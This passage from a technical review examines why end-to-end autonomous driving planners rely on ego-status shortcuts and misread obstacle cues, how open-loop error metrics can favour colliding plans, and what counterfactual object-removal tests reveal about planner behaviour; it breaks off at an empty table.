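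On nuScenes, AD-MLP had an average error of 0.29 metres, against 0.37 for VAD with ego status and 1.03 for UniAD. With past positions alone, AD-MLP's error was 0.97 metres. Adding acceleration lowered it to 0.49, then adding velocity lowered it to 0.35 and adding the command lowered it to 0.29. The command contains information about the path the model has to predict, because the benchmark derives it from where the recorded car went over the next three seconds. AD-MLP's collision rate was slightly higher than VAD's, at 0.19 against 0.14 per cent, a difference of two or three frames. Zhai and colleagues call AD-MLP an impractical toy and present the result as a criticism of the test.

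Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, repeated the experiment without the past positions, which they suspected of leaking the answer. The error was still only 0.35 metres. Because most of nuScenes is straight driving, even continuing straight at the current speed gave an error of 0.83 metres. They also found that both published versions of VAD received ego status. The version with an error of 0.72 metres received it in the module that builds the BEV features, though not in the planner. Without ego status in that module, the error was 1.25 metres.

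They then took the VAD model that receives ego status in both places and changed its inputs without retraining it:

| Input | Average error | Collision rate | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 45.5 |
| Snow added to images | 0.45 m | 0.32% | 36.1 |
| Blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 0.0 |
| Speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 45.5 |
| Speed increased by half | 3.20 m | 3.08% | 45.5 |
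| Speed set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 45.5 |

When VAD was given blank images, it detected nothing, yet its plans were only 9 centimetres worse on average. The collision rate over the full three seconds rose from 0.67 to 1.21 per cent, so the cameras did matter in some frames.

The speed results are weaker evidence than the blank images that the planner neglects the scene. Any sensible planner will plan a shorter path when the speed input is lower, and the test scores that path against one driven at the true speed. The errors in the table are roughly what a planner would produce if its planned distance were proportional to the speed input, which shows that the plan depends strongly on speed.

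Li, Yu and colleagues also built a simple model, BEV-Planner, to see what a planner learns from images when it is trained only to imitate driving, with no perception tasks. An ego token attends to the BEV features, and a small network turns the token into a path. Adding ego status cut the error from 0.55 to 0.35 metres and made training converge much faster. With ego status, the BEV features were active mostly around and behind the car instead of on the road ahead. The researchers conclude that this version learned almost nothing useful from its cameras.

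VAD's perception losses keep objects decodable from its features, but the blank-image test suggests that the planner makes little use of them in most frames. Together, the two experiments support the argument that imitation alone can leave the scene out of the features, and that perception losses can put it back without making the planner depend on it.

Newer benchmarks are harder to solve from ego status alone, but the shortcut has not disappeared. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced the camera features of DrivoR, a strong planner, with features stored from earlier drives past the same place. The stored features contain the road layout but not the current traffic. After fine-tuning, the planner scored 91.1 on NAVSIM, compared with 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with ego status alone. In most of the scenes they examined where the planner stopped at a crosswalk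 or red light, the ego status already showed that the recorded driver was braking. On Bench2Drive, where each scenario starts from a standstill, the score fell from 61.0 with cameras to 34.7 with stored features. These results show how well a planner can score on each benchmark without seeing current traffic. They don't show that DrivoR ignores traffic when it has cameras.

### Decodable and unused in the same scene

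To show that a planner fails to use information available to it, researchers must check, in the same scenes, whether the network's features encode the obstacle and whether the obstacle affects the plan. Cercola and colleagues did this for Alpamayo-1.5. Their probe detected almost perfectly whether an obstacle was present, yet the model planned paths into the obstacle in every scene where it was 8 to 12 metres away.

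They also removed one input at a time on 120 clips of real driving. Removing the ego history changed the planned travel distance about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. On another 120 clips, which the chipmaker NVIDIA had labelled as unusual events, it changed the distance about twelve times as much. The cameras had much more influence on steering. This fits the shortcut explanation, because current speed predicts the next few seconds of speed well but gives no information about where the road bends.

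Some of the tenfold difference may come from the test, since a model that has always planned with its motion history could behave erratically without it. In real scenes with a stationary object near the path, the planned distance correlated with the car's speed (0.65) but not with the distance to the object (0.01). However, those objects didn't require braking, so even a good planner might show a weak correlation with object distance.

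In the simulated scenes, most paths the model planned from 8 metres away included braking for the obstacle, but too late. A planner can also react to the wrong cue. In *PlanT 2.0* (2025), a car's own rotation while steering around an obstacle led the planner to speed up.

### AdaptiveAD: keeping ego status out of perception

In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026) identify the root cause as an architecture that fuses ego status too early. In models like VAD, ego status enters the BEV encoder, the module that builds the BEV features. All later stages then work with features that already contain the car's motion, so the planner can rely on that motion information and ignore the scene.

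AdaptiveAD has two branches. The scene-driven branch builds bird's-eye-view (BEV) features without ego status and extracts agent and map tokens from them. Its ego token then attends to the agents, the map and the BEV features in turn. The ego-driven branch keeps ego status in its BEV encoder, and its ego token attends only to the BEV features. Both branches sample these features along a provisional path, where an obstacle would matter most.

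The final path comes from a third token. This token starts from an average of the scene-driven BEV features, and six layers of attention then add information from both branches.

Without ego status, the scene-driven branch can no longer correct for the car's own movement between frames, so moving objects blur. Tang and colleagues therefore add a distillation loss that trains this branch to imitate the ego-driven branch's BEV features. Another loss trains the model to predict a consistent map whether the car follows the planned path or the recorded one.

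On nuScenes, AdaptiveAD reduced the average error from VAD's 0.61 metres to 0.47 and the collision rate from 0.28 to 0.12 per cent. It scored 86.4 on NAVSIM, compared with 81.2 for VAD, and 49.47 on Bench2Drive, compared with 44.35. AdaptiveAD therefore did better than VAD on all three benchmarks, although its Bench2Drive score is far below those of the best current models.

Tang and colleagues' main evidence that AdaptiveAD relies less on ego status is a speed test like the one in the table above. When the speed input was set to zero, VAD's error rose from 0.61 to 5.54 metres and AdaptiveAD's from 0.47 to 4.08. AdaptiveAD's error was still smaller, but both errors grew about ninefold, and both grew about fivefold when the speed was halved. AdaptiveAD did much better with an impossible input of 100 metres per second, where its error was 5.06 metres and VAD's was 14.93. On Bench2Drive, a speed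 input of zero lowered AdaptiveAD's score by 60 per cent and VAD's by 67 per cent. At plausible speeds, AdaptiveAD is the better planner but only slightly less dependent on its speed input.

The ablation doesn't clearly support the early-fusion explanation either:

| Version | Average error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single branch with ego status | 0.57 m | 0.22% |
| Two branches | 0.62 m | 0.15% |
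| Distillation added | 0.58 m | 0.08% |
| Scene average added to the third token | 0.52 m | 0.12% |
| Map consistency added (full model) | 0.47 m | 0.12% |

Splitting the branches increased the error and lowered the collision rate, as would be expected if the planner had stopped copying the recorded speed and started avoiding obstacles. But the collision rate changed by only 0.07 percentage points, which is a handful of frames on nuScenes. The lowest collision rate came with distillation, which trains the scene-driven branch on features that contain ego status. The ablation also includes no speed-test results for the intermediate versions, so it can't show which component reduced the reliance on speed.

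### Is the data or the architecture to blame?

A shortcut needs a correlation in the data and a way for the network to use it. Driving data contain the correlation, and not only in nuScenes. *Learning Multiple Probabilistic Decisions from Latent World Model in Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) classifies 59 per cent of the scenarios in Waymo's motion dataset as straight driving and 25 per cent as stationary. Ego status is much less useful where the driving is more varied. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested AD-MLP on such data and found it had the largest open-loop error of the models compared and a closed-loop success rate of 1 per cent. This shows that the shortcut stops working on varied driving, but not that a model with cameras would learn to use them instead.

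Collecting more of the same data may not help. Codevilla and colleagues warn that performance can even fall as a dataset grows, if examples of common behaviour accumulate faster than examples of rare reactions. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a robot-learning problem where copying an input solves the imitation task exactly, so no amount of data would remove the shortcut. It also notes that some researchers don't call such failures "causal confusion" and instead attribute them to feedback between a policy's actions and its later inputs.

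The case for blaming the architecture is weaker, at least for early fusion. VAD already had ego status in its BEV encoder when its error was 0.72 metres, and adding it again at the last stage cut the error to 0.37, so the planner can evidently use ego status that arrives late as well. Removing the input may not be enough, because a model that sees several frames can estimate its own speed from them. Cercola and colleagues tested one planner without an ego status input, VaVAM, and in closed loop it collided in the same scenes as Alpamayo-1.5 and at the same rate. The two models differ in too many other ways for this result to show whether removing the input helps.

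The training method may matter more than either. In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) trained the same small network in two ways on the same human drives. The network received the positions of other road users directly, so perception played no part. In simulation, it scored 53.64 after learning to copy recorded actions, and 90.38 after practicing in replayed scenes with a reward for staying close to the human's position and speed.

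Ego status helped the network under this closed-loop training, but it hurt planners that learned by copying recorded driving. Canevaro and colleagues point out that one of these, Diffusion Planner, loses nearly 10 percentage points in closed-loop performance when it receives extra ego status inputs. The networks differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, but the result makes sense because a planner that drives during training and fails to brake ends up close to a stopped vehicle at full speed, the situation missing from the recordings, and loses reward.

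An experiment could separate these explanations by varying one factor at a time. Researchers could train the same network on datasets of equal size that contain different shares of frames from just before the driver brakes. They could repeat this with ego status entering the network early, late or not at all, and with open-loop and closed-loop training. None of the studies above includes this full comparison.

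Average path error would be a poor measure of whether a planner responds to obstacles. In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) suppressed objects that influenced SparseDrive's plans despite being physically irrelevant, and the standard open-loop measures changed by less than 0.1 metres. A better measure would be how much the plan changes when a stopped vehicle appears ahead and the ego status stays the same. If the data are the main cause, this response should grow with the share of pre-braking frames in the training data, whatever the architecture. If early fusion is the main cause, moving ego status to a later stage should strengthen the response even with the original data. If open-loop training is the main cause, letting the planner drive during training should strengthen the response without any change to the data or architecture.

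## Why can a planner react to an obstacle and still plan a path that hits it?

A planner that responds to an obstacle can still hit it if it has learned the wrong response. For instance, it may swerve by the same amount every time, no matter how close the obstacle is. Such errors are hard to study in camera-based models because a strange plan could also come from a faulty detection.

*PlanT 2.0* avoids this problem by studying a planner, also called PlanT 2.0, that takes no images as input. The planner drives in the CARLA simulator, which gives it the true position, size, heading and speed of the objects around the car, along with the route, the speed limit and a coarse map. It outputs 20 points that set the steering and 8 points over the next two seconds that set the speed. It learned by imitating PDM-Lite, a rule-based driving program, on about 500,000 frames.

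PlanT 2.0 performs well in the CARLA simulator, scoring 92.4 on Bench2Drive, compared with 97.0 for PDM-Lite and 86.8 for the best sensor-based model in the comparison. Many of its remaining failures happened while it was steering around an obstacle. Missed detections can't explain these failures, because the simulator supplies the objects to the planner. The one exception in the paper is a set of crashes into roadside fences, which aren't among the planner's inputs.

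### Editing the scene

In the original scene, a construction site blocks the car's lane. The site has a large warning sign with traffic cones behind it, and PlanT 2.0 normally steers around it. When the researchers moved the site to the opposite lane, the planned path still swerved as if the car's own lane were blocked. It also swerved when the site was to the right of the lane. When they removed the cones but left the sign in place, the planner didn't react.

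PlanT 2.0 had apparently learned to swerve when cones are present rather than when something blocks its path. CARLA's construction sites all look much alike, so the two rules give the same result in the training data. This is a shortcut like the reliance on ego status, except that the cue is part of the obstacle.

The planner also failed when the cue was present but the car started closer to the site than usual. The path kept roughly the same slope and ran into the site. For example, a planner may have learned to move the car 3 metres sideways over 15 metres of road. If the obstacle is 8 metres away, the car will have moved only 1.6 metres sideways when it gets there. PDM-Lite makes nearly the same lane change every time, so the training data contain few examples of a steeper one.

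In other scenes, PlanT 2.0 steered around the obstacle but returned to its lane too early and scraped the obstacle's side. The researchers conclude that the planned path was wrong, not that the car strayed from a good one, because PDM-Lite uses the same steering and speed controller and doesn't have this problem. PDM-Lite passes very close to obstacles, so a small error in copying it is enough to cause a collision.

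Two further edits changed the planned speed:

- In four scenes where oncoming traffic should have made the car wait, the researchers turned the car by hand. Once it had turned 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving. PDM-Lite pulls out only when the road is clear, so in the training data a turned car means a clear road.
- In a scene with a crossing pedestrian, they raised the speed limit from 50 to 120 km/h. The planned stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian. PlanT 2.0 doesn't receive the car's current speed, and it seems to estimate it from the speed limit.

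The researchers had left out the current speed because the causal confusion it caused outweighed its benefits. This removed one shortcut but still allowed the model to learn another.

Most of these results come from single example scenes, so they show that a failure can happen but not how often. The explanations are less certain than the failures themselves because the researchers inferred them from the training data and PDM-Lite's behaviour. They didn't retrain the planner on more varied data to see whether the failures went away.

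### How a colliding plan can have a lower error

Imitation training would correct these mistakes if a collision always produced a large error, but often it doesn't. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and has to pass a parked car. The human driver leaves a gap of 0.5 metres. Now compare three plans, each with six points over three seconds:

| Plan | ADE | Gap to parked car |
|---|---|---|
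| Human's speed, 0.7 m closer to the parked car | 0.70 m | −0.2 m (collision) |
| Human's speed, 0.7 m further from the parked car | 0.70 m | 1.2 m |
| Human's path at 9 metres per second | 1.75 m | 0.5 m |

The slower plan falls behind the human by 0.5 metres at the first point and 3 metres at the last, for an average error of 1.75 metres. It is safe, yet its error is two and a half times that of the plan that hits the parked car. Training on squared errors would widen the ratio to almost eight. ADE is also the same for the first two plans, because it measures the size of an error and not its direction. An error of 0.7 metres isn't unusual, since VAD's average on nuScenes is 0.72.

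Results from full planners are consistent with this. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* compared the open-loop error of seven models with their closed-loop driving scores and found no significant correlation (−0.36, p = 0.43), though seven models are too few to rule out a moderate one. UniAD had the lowest error but the second-worst driving score, so choosing the model with the lowest error would have been a mistake.

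*Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) compared individual plans by VaVAM with the human path in a closed-loop simulator. The median plan was 1.2 metres from the human path in runs that ended in a collision, and 2.0 metres in runs that the car completed. Part of this difference may arise because a crash ends the run before the car has time to drift from the recorded route. Even so, closeness to the human path did not indicate that a plan was safe.

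Along the planned path, the car would overlap another road user at 1.2 per cent of first points, 8.2 per cent of points at 2.5 seconds and 3.5 per cent of endpoints. A plan can therefore pass through an obstacle and still end in a sensible place beyond it.

More imitation training can make driving less safe. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapts the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot to closed-loop driving in reconstructed scenes. The version trained for longer on recordings had the lowest open-loop error among the related versions, but it also added the most at-fault failures.

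### What a collision loss adds

To see what a collision penalty like VAD's does to the three plans above, take a simple version that adds a penalty of 1 for each metre by which the gap falls short of 1 metre. Assume that two of the six points in each plan are beside the parked car, and average the penalty over all six points:

| Plan | ADE | Collision penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 m closer | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
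| 0.7 m further | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| 1 metre per second slower | 1.75 | 0.17 | 1.92 |

The penalty separates the first two plans, so training now pushes the path away from the parked car. But the colliding plan still has a lower total than the slow one, and only a penalty weight above 4.5 would reverse that order. With such a weight, the total is lowest at a gap of 1 metre from the parked car, even though the human left half a metre. On a narrow street, the extra gap could push the plan into the oncoming lane.

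How much a collision loss helps also depends on what it measures. VAD's loss uses the model's own forecasts, and only the most probable one for each object. If the model misses a car or predicts it in the wrong place, the plan gets no penalty for driving into the car's actual position. A plan that is still at full speed ten metres behind a stopped car also gets no penalty, so the loss does little to train the model to brake early.

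Xiong and colleagues point out that UniAD's collision loss depends on how much the boxes overlap but not on speed, so it can penalize a scrape in a car park as heavily as a high-speed crash. They attribute the remaining collisions to the small number of dangerous situations in the training data.

### Wrong forecasts

A planner can leave room around the place where it expects an object to be and still hit the object somewhere else. Suppose a model gives a cyclist a 60 per cent chance of riding straight on and a 40 per cent chance of turning across the car's path. Driving on at full speed is safe in the first case but causes a collision in the second. VAD's collision loss includes only the first case, so this plan receives no penalty. *PPAD* (2023) instead multiplies the penalty for each forecast by its probability and adds up the results. If the collision has a penalty of 1, the plan receives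 a penalty of 0.4. This helps only if the turn is among the forecasts and has a realistic probability.

The counts of collisions with detected objects include such errors. Xiong and colleagues checked plans against the models' own predictions and found only about half of the collisions. The same check with the true future positions found all of them, as it must, because they define a collision by the same rule. The first check therefore missed the other half because of errors in what the models detected or forecast. How many it missed because of forecasting errors alone is unknown.

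Planners without a separate forecast can make the same kind of mistake. In one CARLA scenario, a parked vehicle pulls out in front of the car. PlanT 2.0 learned to slow down before the vehicle moves, apparently because it recognises the arrangement of parked cars. When the researchers placed the car less than 6 metres from the vehicle, the model planned to drive on at 36 km/h and hit the vehicle. In the training data, the vehicle had always pulled out before the car got that close. Braking too soon can produce this situation in a normal run, because the simulator uses the car's speed to time the vehicle's move.

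*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) takes a scenario where an emergency vehicle crosses a junction without having the right of way, and replaces that vehicle with an ordinary car. Collisions increased noticeably for PlanT 2.0 and for SimLingo, a model that drives from one camera. Both planners seem to plan as if ordinary cars will give way. PlanT 2.0, at least, had the other car's correct position and speed throughout.

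The plan's timing can also be wrong. The final version of the model in *Lao Siji* had 44 at-fault frontal collisions over three sets of runs, many of them with crossing or oncoming traffic. The human driver's timing is known for 35 of these, and in 31 the model was ahead of the human, by a median of 2 seconds. Because the other traffic follows a recording, arriving two seconds early can put the car in front of vehicles that the human never met. *Lao Siji* warns that its speed rules may have contributed to this lead.

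### Averaging two safe paths

If there are two good ways around an obstacle, a planner that outputs only one path may choose something in between. Suppose that in many similar scenes, half of the drivers pass 1.5 metres to the left of an obstacle and half pass 1.5 metres to the right. Let *x* be the planner's sideways position, with the obstacle at 0. The average squared error is:

½(*x* − 1.5)² + ½(*x* + 1.5)² = *x*² + 2.25

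This is smallest at *x* = 0, where the car hits the obstacle. Choosing either safe side would double the error to 4.5. If 60 per cent of drivers go one way, the loss is smallest 0.3 metres towards that side, where the car still hits the obstacle.

With absolute error, which VAD uses, an even split gives every position from −1.5 to 1.5 the same average error, so the loss neither favours nor discourages a collision. With a 60–40 split, the more common side has the lowest average error. Averaging should therefore be less of a problem for planners trained this way. The same arithmetic applies to time, for example when half of the drivers cross a junction before an approaching car and half wait until it has passed.

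The evidence that averaging causes collisions in practice is indirect. *SparseDrive* (2024) compared several versions of its planner, and the one limited to a single path had the highest collision rate. *PlanT 2.0* found that planning steering and speed with separate sets of points, instead of one shared set, more than halved its planner's collisions with vehicles. The paper suggests that this keeps uncertainty about speed from distorting the steering. Neither paper checked whether the colliding paths ran between two safe ones.

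Generating several paths may not help. *FlowR2A* explains that each recorded scene contains only one human path to learn from, so a diffusion planner can learn to ignore its random starting noise and produce almost the same path every time. A basic diffusion planner's candidate paths have a diversity score of 0.001, compared with 0.419 for DiffusionDrive's.

### Choosing an unsafe candidate

A planner that produces varied candidate paths can still choose a bad one. FlowR2A generates 60 candidates, and a small network called the mode selector chooses among them by predicting the parts of each path's NAVSIM score. Hydra-MDP chooses from its fixed vocabulary of paths in much the same way.

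Besides the collision with a missed vehicle, the paper shows three other typical failures on navtest. In the first, the car follows the vehicle ahead too closely. In the second, it drifts over the edge of the drivable area. In the third, the selector ranks an unsafe path above safe ones, which sometimes happens even when most of the 60 candidates are safe, according to the paper. The paper gives no rate for these selection errors but describes the selector as easier to improve than perception.

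Some planners often generate unsafe candidate paths. *FlowR2A* also scored the worst candidate in every scene, which caused an at-fault collision in at least 45 per cent of scenes for DiffusionDrive, 35 per cent for iPad and 6 per cent for FlowR2A. After selection, all three planners had a no-collision score above 98 out of 100, so their selectors reject nearly all of the colliding paths.

A good selector can still fail because it has to be right about every dangerous candidate. If 5 of the 60 paths lead to a collision and the selector has a 2 per cent chance of rating each one as safe, the chance of at least one such error is almost 10 per cent, assuming the errors are independent. The selector may then choose the misjudged path because it makes more progress. *FlowR2A* notes that the highest-scoring paths tend to lie at the limit of what is safe, where a small prediction error matters most.

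The plan chosen also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Tripling the weight on time to collision raised FlowR2A's no-collision score from 98.8 to 99.1 without retraining. Progress fell from 90.1 to 88.0, and the overall score fell by only 0.2 points. So in some scenes, a safer path was available, but the planner didn't choose it under the default weights.

Preferring human-like paths isn't enough to prevent collisions. In *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026), a loss that trained the planner to select more human-like candidates brought its paths closer to the human path but didn't reduce collisions on its own. SparseDrive instead lowers the score of candidates that conflict with its own forecasts. This cut its collision rate on nuScenes from 0.12 to 0.08 per cent, a difference of only a few frames. The method also depends on the forecasts being right.

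### Do camera-based models fail in the same way?

The PlanT 2.0 paper traces most of the failures to the training data and to PDM-Lite, which many sensor-based models in CARLA also learn from, so it expects its conclusions to hold for those models too.

*Fail2Drive*, by the same team, tests this in closed loop. It has 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains an unfamiliar change, such as a new type of obstacle. The scores below combine the driving score with the share of routes completed without an infraction:

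| Model | Input | Familiar route | Changed route |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 86.4 | 64.8 |
| SimLingo | One camera | 80.9 | 62.2 |
| TransFuser++ | Cameras and LiDAR | 80.8 | 67.5 |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 72.4 | 61.5 |
| Extended PDM-Lite | True simulator state | 96.3 | 94.6 |

All four learned planners lost 15 to 25 per cent of their score. The rule-based program, which the researchers had extended to handle the new scenarios, lost almost none, so the changed routes were solvable.

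The construction site gave similar results for some models, but the cues differed. PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to 0 without the cones, which confirms the earlier finding over complete drives. TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 to 0 without the warning sign, and the researchers suspect that it had learned the shape of the standard site in its LiDAR data. Removing the sign only reduced SimLingo's score from 76 to 56. Dependence on some familiar part of the scene seems common among driving models, but they don't all depend on cones as PlanT 2.0 does.

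In a scenario where vehicles or hay bales completely block the road, Gerstenecker and colleagues show that TransFuser++, a sensor-based model, put a box around a vehicle and still planned to drive into it at full speed. In other scenes, TransFuser++ produced no box for an obstacle that was clearly visible in its LiDAR data, and both it and HiP-AD often missed or misclassified low-bodied animals such as pigs and crocodiles. Both perception and planning failures therefore contribute to the drop in sensor-based models' scores, and *Fail2Drive* doesn't separate them.

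Some of PlanT 2.0's errors were weaker or mostly absent in other models. PlanT 2.0 made a full swerve to avoid a construction site that wasn't in its way, and another to avoid a mailbox on the centre line. SimLingo slowed down for a construction site in the next lane but usually drove on, while TransFuser++ and HiP-AD were largely unaffected by irrelevant objects. PlanT 2.0 may be more sensitive to such objects because it receives them only as boxes, and the box for a mailbox can look much like the box for a traffic cone.

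It is less certain that these failures occur on real roads. *LaWanle* (2026) leaves CARLA benchmarks out of its comparison because models can overfit to the simulator's few scripted scenes. Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation. Human drivers vary much more than PDM-Lite in when they pull out and how much room they leave, so planners trained on human driving are probably less likely to learn a single fixed swerve. These planners may still fail when an obstacle is unusually close, since recordings of human driving rarely include that situation.

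## What does removing an object from the scene reveal about the plan?

A direct way to test whether a planner uses an obstacle is to remove it from the scene, run the model again and compare the two plans. The scene edits that exposed PlanT 2.0's reliance on traffic cones were counterfactual tests of this kind. Such a test can show which objects affect a plan, but it can mislead if the edit leaves traces of the object or if something else in the scene would prompt the same response.

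### Running the test

1. Record the model's plan for the original scene.
2. Remove one object. Keep the route, the ego status and all other objects the same, along with the random seed if the model samples its paths.
3. Run the model again and measure how far the plan has moved.
4. Repeat this with edits that shouldn't matter, and check whether the object's effect is larger than theirs.

The usual measure is the average distance between the two plans:

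path change = (1/T) × Σ |planned point at time *t* with the object − planned point at time *t* without it|

The path change uses the same calculation as ADE, but it compares two plans from one model, so it measures the object's influence rather than the plan's quality. In the earlier example of a car approaching a stopped vehicle, the path change between braking and driving on is 4.7 metres.

Researchers can remove the object from the camera image, from the list of objects that a planner like PlanT 2.0 receives, or from the tokens inside the network. Erasing the object from the image tests the whole model, while deleting its token only tests the planner.

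### How large a change counts?

PlanT 2.0's plan can change even when the scene doesn't. The model receives its objects in a list, and reordering the list slightly alters the planned speed and path. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, measured these changes and used the 99th percentile as a noise floor, which was 2.0 metres per second for speed and 1.5 metres for the path. They then removed objects one at a time in more than 80,000 simulated scenes and gave each object a score:

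relevance = the larger of (speed change / 2.0) and (path change / 1.5)

An object counts as relevant if its score is above 1. For example, if removing a slow car changes the speed by 3 metres per second and the path by 0.3 metres, the score is 1.5. The noise floor filters out noise, but it can also hide real effects, such as a 1-metre path change that could determine whether the self-driving car scrapes a parked vehicle. Other models need their own noise floors.

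Removing objects that don't matter to a human driver is a more demanding control. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had five people per scene mark every road user that might influence how a Waymo car drives. On average, 87 per cent of the road users received no marks. The researchers deleted all of these at once and tested models that forecast the car's path from object positions. The average change in a scene's forecasting error was 25 to 38 per cent of the original error, depending on the model. These models aren't end-to-end planners, and deleting most of the traffic is a much bigger edit than removing one car. Still, a change in the plan when an obstacle disappears isn't strong evidence until researchers know how much the plan changes when irrelevant objects disappear.

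CADET (Guo et al.) made this comparison in SparseDrive by blanking the tokens of 4,016 detected objects, one at a time, in 81 nuScenes frames and rerunning only the planning head. A formula based on position, speed, type and detection confidence determined which objects were relevant, meaning they could physically matter. Relevant objects had about 9.5 times as much effect on the plan as irrelevant ones. However, the most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the plan about as much as the average relevant object. This is partly because the comparison is between an average and a maximum taken over roughly 40 irrelevant objects per frame.

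### Reading a plan that hits the object

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a stationary vehicle 20 metres ahead, which the perception head has reported. The model plans three seconds of driving in the same lane, so any plan longer than 20 metres hits the vehicle. Removing the vehicle could have one of these results:

| Planned distance with the vehicle | Planned distance without it | Likely explanation |
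|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 30 m | The planner ignored the vehicle |
| 24 m | 30 m | The planner braked for the vehicle, but not enough |
| 24 m | 24 m | The planner braked for another reason |
| 30 m | 24 m | The vehicle made the planner go faster |

If the planner ignored the vehicle, it may be relying on a shortcut such as ego status. If it braked too little, it took the vehicle into account but learned the wrong response. A planner might also speed up if the model misclassifies the stationary vehicle as moving traffic and plans to match its speed.

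When the plans with and without the object brake equally, the planner may be continuing a deceleration already present in the ego status. Researchers can avoid this by choosing frames from before the driver brakes.

The largest removal studies use ordinary driving scenes rather than scenes where the model plans a collision. They show which objects tend to influence a plan, but not how often a model plans a collision because it ignores the obstacle rather than because it responds badly to it.

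### Erasing objects from nuScenes images

Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, ran the test on real camera images using Counterfactual Vision Action Analysis (CVAA). From each of 210 nuScenes scenes, they took the front-camera image with the most objects. An image generator then erased one object at a time and filled the gap with realistic background (inpainting). This produced 3,062 pairs of original and edited images.

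They tested one model, Alpamayo 1, a predecessor of Alpamayo-1.5. It samples several paths for each image, so they measured how far the average path moved. These are the results for the main types of object:

| Object | Number | Average path change | Scenes where it had the largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.66 m | 9 |
| Truck | 183 | 0.51 m | 30 |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.48 m | 41 |
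| Person | 604 | 0.46 m | 48 |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.35 m | 78 |

Cars most often had the largest effect, mainly because there were so many of them. Erasing a traffic light changed the planned path more on average than erasing a car, even though traffic lights take up little of the image. The average change was 0.76 metres for red lights and 0.23 metres for green ones, although the researchers could identify the colour of only 119 lights.

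Other results are harder to explain. The 17 fire hydrants had an average effect of 0.54 metres, which was larger than the average for people. In one scene, the most influential object was a tennis racket. In another case, a pedestrian who had already crossed the road ranked above one who was stepping into the car's path.

These could be shortcuts or noise. When Panda and colleagues repeated the test with three random seeds, only 39.7 per cent of the top-three objects stayed in the top three. They don't report a control edit, such as repainting a patch of empty road, so it's unclear how much of the change comes from the editing itself. Objects with the largest effect in their scene covered 38,706 pixels on average, compared with 13,932 for those ranked second. Large vehicles may matter more because they are close, but erasing them also requires the image generator to fill in more of the picture.

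Removing an object brought the model's best path closer to the human driver's in 49.3 per cent of cases. Panda and colleagues take this as a sign that the model doesn't simply follow the most safety-critical object. But random changes to the path would also bring it closer about half the time.

The researchers also blanked every camera except the front one and supplied a single still image, so the model couldn't see other road users move. They consider the patterns for types of object reliable, but not the rankings of individual objects. Even the averages for each type may partly reflect the size of the edit.

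Panda and colleagues also checked whether removing an object changed the features that Alpamayo 1's language model passes to its path generator. They labelled each change in the features as large or small, depending on whether it was above or below the median, and did the same for the change in path error. The two labels matched in about 66 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected if they were unrelated. In about 17 per cent, the features changed a lot but the path error changed little, which could mean that the model detected the object's absence but made little use of it.

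### Shadows, glare and other traces

Editing a car out of the scene may leave behind its shadow, its reflection or the glow of its tail lights. If the plan stays the same, the planner may be responding to these traces.

An edit can also change more than intended. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) used an automatic image editor to add pedestrians and stop signs or change the colour of traffic lights, while keeping the car's past motion and route fixed. In one failed edit, the editor put a stop sign in an odd place, warped the scene and deleted some parked cars. If the model's plan differed for that image, any of these changes could be the cause.

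In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) used several checks against such artefacts. They erased each object from every camera view and video frame in which it appeared. To choose an editing tool, they asked five people to rate the results of three candidates on a five-point scale. They chose ObjectClear, which can edit outside the object's outline to remove its shadow and reflections. It scored 4.67 for removing these, while the other two scored 3.21 and 3.44.

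The researchers then checked the edited images and excluded scenes with visible traces, such as the red glow from an erased vehicle's tail lights. The edits seem to have worked, since the models' written reasoning no longer mentioned the erased objects. But a network might still detect traces that people can't see.

Manalu and colleagues also compared each path change with the effect of blanking all the cameras, which moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by 3.28 metres on average. An object whose removal moves the path by 0.33 metres has about a tenth of that effect. This comparison makes it easier to compare models that depend on their cameras to different degrees, but it doesn't measure how much an irrelevant edit would move the path.

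A simulator can avoid leftover traces by rendering the scene again without the object or its shadow. Blanking the object's token, as in CADET, also avoids image artefacts, but other tokens may already contain information about the object, and the planner may never have received a blank token during training.

### When either of two causes is enough

Removing an object can miss a cause when another object would cause the same response. *Who Make Drivers Stop?* (Li, Chan and Chen, 2020), an early study that used removal to find the object a driver was stopping for, gives the example of a car waiting behind another at a red light. If the car in front disappears, the driver still has to wait for the light. The plan doesn't change, even though the car in front would have been enough on its own to stop the driver.

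Panda and colleagues suspect that Alpamayo 1 often combines such cues, for example when a pedestrian is on the crosswalk and two traffic lights are red. This could also help explain their unstable rankings, because random variation can easily change the order if removing any one cue has little effect.

The same problem affects tests that remove a whole type of input. In an earlier causal analysis, Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, studied DriveInsight, a model that drives in CARLA using cameras and LiDAR. The simulator also gives it the true obstacles, traffic lights, map and route. The researchers set one input at a time to zero and measured how well the model drove:

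| Input removed | Driving score |
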